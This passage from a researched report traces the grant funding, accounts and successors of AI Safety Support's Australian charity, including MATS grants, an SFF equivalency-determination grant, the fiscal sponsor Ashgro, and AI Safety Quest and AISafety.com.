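Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, was the charity's largest known donor.

| Date | Amount | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | $42,000 | Jaime Sevilla's research group |
| April 2023 | Part of $408,971 | Owain Evans's research |
| May 2023 | $146,165 | ARENA |
| November 2023 | $732,631 | MATS, winter 2023–24 |
| January 2024 | $617,000 | Astra Fellowship |
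| May 2024 | $2,381,609 (two grants) | MATS, sixth and seventh rounds |
| October 2024 | $709,567 | MATS extension |
| **Total without the Evans grants** | **$4,628,972** | |

About 83% of the total was for MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024), MATS gives its scholars talks, workshops and research mentorship, and connects them with AI safety researchers in Berkeley. It costs far more than AISS did; its October 2024 extension alone cost more than all of AISS's known grants combined. The extension allowed up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research, according to *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

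ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the programming skills that safety research requires. The Astra Fellowship places newcomers with experienced researchers. Sevilla's group studied trends in machine learning. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Research on Trends in Machine Learning*, a copy of Open Philanthropy's entry, the $42,000 was for scaling it up. The grant probably dates from early 2022 or before, since the group became the research organisation Epoch AI that year.

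Evans was studying whether machine learning models have situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what they are and what situation they are in. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* (2023) reports three grants totalling $408,971, one each to the charity, Effective Ventures Foundation USA and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), but does not say how much each received.

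Each of these grants was for a named programme, and none was for AISS's coaching, newsletter or events. The coaching could have benefited only if the charity kept a percentage of each grant for administration, as sponsors usually do, and spent some of it on costs it shared with AISS. The charity's fee rate is not public, but about 96% of the total in the table came after the coaching had stopped, too late for fees on those grants to help.

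### Holtman's grant and "equivalency determination"

In the first half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $269,000 of Tallinn's money for Holtman Systems Research. SFF's grant list gives the recipient as "AI Safety Support Ltd - Equivalency Determination", and this is the only entry in which the charity is the recipient.

The term comes from American tax law. A private foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends gifts) can easily give to an American public charity, but giving to a foreign one takes more work. The funder can supervise the grant closely by vetting the recipient, signing an agreement about what the money is for, and collecting reports until the recipient has spent it. Or it can determine that the foreign charity is equivalent to an American public charity, usually relying on written advice from a lawyer or accountant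 who has examined the charity's constitution, activities and sources of income. The funder can then treat the charity much like an American one.

SFF's wording presumably means that somebody had made, or was going to make, such a determination for the charity. It concerns only legal status, not the quality of the charity's work or Holtman's.

SFF sent its later grants for Holtman, made jointly with AI Standards Lab, through the Players Philanthropy Fund, an American charity. These grants were $184,000 in 2024, $228,000 in 2025 and $48,000 in 2026, plus a matching pledge. SFF gave no reason for the change, though with an American sponsor the donor doesn't need an equivalency determination.

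### The charity's accounts

The charity's growth began well before the coaching stopped. Its revenue jumped to $3.0 million in 2022, when Hepburn was still running AISS, and reached $5.7 million in 2023.

The charity kept almost none of this money. CivicGraph reports a loss of $337 for 2022 and a surplus of $30,000 for 2023, about half a percent of revenue. Fiscal sponsors often report revenue and expenses that nearly match, because accountants can treat money held for a project as a debt and count it as revenue only when the sponsor spends it. The charity paid out $4.7 million in grants in 2023, which leaves about $0.9 million for everything else, including the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff and perhaps bills it paid directly for its projects.

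According to CivicGraph, the charity had net assets of $27,000 at the end of its 2023 financial year. Assuming these are Australian dollars, that was about US$18,000, or roughly four months of the salary that the LTFF had paid Hepburn. The charity therefore could not have funded the coaching for long with its own money, even though millions were passing through its bank account.

The Australian register lists the charity under the business number 72 653 039 984. CivicGraph's copy of the accounts does not give the end date of each financial year. According to QWALC's *Is your Annual Information Statement due now*, the typical reporting year runs from 1 July to 30 June, and a charity must apply to use a different one. If the charity used the typical year, its 2023 year ended a month before Hepburn announced the pause, and all the MATS grants in the table came later.

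In that case, the known grants account for only 22% of that year's revenue of about US$3.8 million. ARENA's grant, Holtman's grant and all of the Evans money add up to $824,000. If the charity used calendar years instead, the November 2023 grant for MATS would also count, but the share would still be only about 41%. Most of the money must have come from grants missing here, whether from Open Philanthropy or someone else, so the total of $4.6 million is a minimum for what the charity handled.

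Open Philanthropy was still sending the charity money in October 2024, but what happened after that is unclear. CivicGraph's data are dated June 2026 but include no accounts later than 2023. Statements are due six months after the year ends, so on the standard calendar the charity should have filed those for 2024 and 2025 by then. However, CivicGraph may be using an old copy of the register, so the missing accounts are weak evidence that the charity missed a deadline or closed.

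Its revenue has probably fallen, though, because clients have left. SFF paid its 2023 grants for MATS through BERI, but from 2024 it paid MATS Research, Inc., the programme's own company. Epoch AI, the successor to Sevilla's group, received SFF money through Rethink Priorities in 2024 and directly in 2026. Holtman, a third former client, moved to an American sponsor. It is normal for a sponsor to lose clients, since a project that grows large enough can afford its own accountant.

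### Ashgro

Of the charity's services, fiscal sponsorship has the clearest successor, because Hepburn went on to provide it full-time at a new organisation, Ashgro. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, a sponsored project legally becomes part of Ashgro, and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro handles the accounts, legal matters and tax compliance, and typically charges 5% to 10% of the project's revenue, depending on the project's size and complexity. It accepts AI safety projects from most countries. Ashgro is an American public charity, so American foundations can give to it without an equivalency determination.

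The charity and Ashgro evidently operated at the same time for a while. SFF named Ashgro as a recipient in the second half of 2023, while Open Philanthropy was still making grants to the charity. The charity did not close so that Ashgro could replace it, and there is no public record of it transferring its existing projects.

SFF's list gives an idea of how Ashgro grew:

| SFF round | Grants paid only to Ashgro | Total |
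|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2 | $510,000 |
| 2024 | 4 | $830,000 |
| 2025 | 7 | $1,203,000 |
| 2026 | 6 | $641,000 |

These figures leave out matching pledges, which depend on the project raising money elsewhere, and two grants that Ashgro shared with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At its usual rates, Ashgro would have earned about $160,000 to $320,000 on this $3.2 million, plus any fees on grants from other funders.

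Ashgro's income is more secure than that of AISS, which depended on one grant after another. Ashgro earns money whenever one of its clients wins a grant, so one slow decision is unlikely to put it out of business. It still depends on much the same donors as AISS did, and would suffer if they all cut back at once, as they did after FTX collapsed. It also loses successful clients. The research group Timaeus received $455,000 and then $343,000 through Ashgro, but by 2025 SFF was paying Timaeus's own company. Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, praised "JJ and the team" as responsive and knowledgeable in a testimonial that Ashgro chose to print in *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*.

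Ashgro was also meant to host *The Fund For AI Safety*, which would support people working against existential risks from AI. A donation page listed the fund as "coming soon", but nothing suggests that the fund ever made a grant.

### Who helps newcomers now

Two projects have taken over much of what AISS did for newcomers. AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group, offers introductory calls. The group Alignment Ecosystem Development maintains AISafety.com, which lists courses, events, funders and communities.

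| AISS's service | What followed | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory calls | AI Safety Quest and other advisers | Available |
| Training listings | AISafety.com's events and training page | Available |
| Slack group | The same group carried on | Very active |
| Newsletter | AISafety.com's weekly newsletter on events covers part of the ground | AISS's own has stopped |
| Links page | Linsefors kept it up for a time, and AISafety.com overlaps with it | Last known update in December 2024 |
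| Health coaching | No known successor | Unknown |

AI Safety Quest mostly filled a gap left by AISS rather than taking over one of its services. It was already advising people before AISS closed, when news coverage of AI risk was sending both organisations more newcomers than they could easily handle. In July 2023, a commenter on Hepburn's announcement welcomed AI Safety Quest as a grassroots version of several of AISS's main duties. The closest thing to a handover is a note by Linsefors on AISS's links page, which recommends AI Safety Quest to people who feel overwhelmed.

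AI Safety Quest's calls last 30 minutes. In 2025 it was looking for two more volunteers, who would each take one to four calls a week and commit to six months. Together they could match or exceed Hepburn's rate of two new people a week. Because volunteers don't need a salary, AI Safety Quest could survive the sort of funding gap that ended AISS, as long as people kept volunteering.

However, the calls are probably not as good as AISS's were for someone who needs an introduction. AI Safety Quest tells applicants that its advisers are typically not experts in the field, though it trains them and expects them to help callers meet like-minded people. Hepburn had spent three years getting to know who was working on what, and a volunteer who stays for six months can hardly build up the same contacts. As with AISS, it is uncertain whether the calls make much difference to people's careers.

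Many callers may not need an expert. In a comment on *New homepage for AI safety resources*, the post that announced AISafety.com's redesign, someone familiar with AI Safety Quest's calls wrote that its advisers shared the site more than any other resource and could run about a third of their calls as a guided tour of it. This fits what Linsefors remembered of her survey, in which a substantial share of people had asked for help that already existed. But AISafety.com's own research found that many regular users knew only one or two of its ten resource pages, so some people do seem to need help using the site.

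AI Safety Quest still had an active Discord server in March 2026, according to AISafety.com's directory *In-person AI safety communities*, which also covers online groups. At about the same time, AISafety.com's home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, advertised free one-to-one calls with a range of advisers.

Some funders were also still willing to pay for coaching. In the first half of 2023, when AISS was probably running out of money, SFF recommended $683,000 for Arkose, well over all of AISS's known grants combined. Linsefors's page describes Arkose as career coaching for machine learning professionals interested in technical safety work. Those clients already had the technical skills that many of Hepburn's callers were still learning, so a funder could reasonably expect more from each conversation. Nobody has said whether AISS applied in the same round. Arkose does not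 appear in SFF's later rounds, so it may also have had trouble renewing its funding.

*List of AI safety newsletters and other resources* credits AISS with aisafety.training, the database of courses, conferences and other events that Hepburn announced in January 2023. By December 2024, Linsefors's page was sending people to AISafety.com's calendar of upcoming programmes instead. The calendar also has a weekly newsletter, according to *New homepage for AI safety resources*. No announcement of a handover is known, but there may have been a private agreement to pass on the listings. Either way, Hepburn kept a connection with the listings, because SFF pays its grants for AISafety.com through Ashgro: $91,000 to Alignment Ecosystem Development in 2025 and $150,000 for the site in 2026.

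The Slack group continued after the closure with little disruption. When asked about it in July 2023, Hepburn said there was no need to shut it down because moderating it had not been much of a burden, but he wanted someone else to take it over. It is not clear whether anyone did. In 2026, *In-person AI safety communities* called it the biggest real-time online community of people interested in AI safety.

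The links page needs more upkeep, but Linsefors describes its maintenance as sporadic. After her update in December 2024, it still listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed that April. AISafety.com covers most of the same subjects and has funding for updates, so newcomers have probably not lost much.

Health coaching is the service most likely to have disappeared. The coach, Shay, had offered free sessions to people in AI safety before she partnered with AI Safety Support, and a "generous donation" then allowed her to expand her work. She did not name the donor or the amount, so this gift is also missing from AISS's known funding. She may have carried on by herself after 2023, but no other organisation is known to have taken over the service. The mentorship scheme has no obvious successor either. MATS provides mentors, but only to the people it selects.
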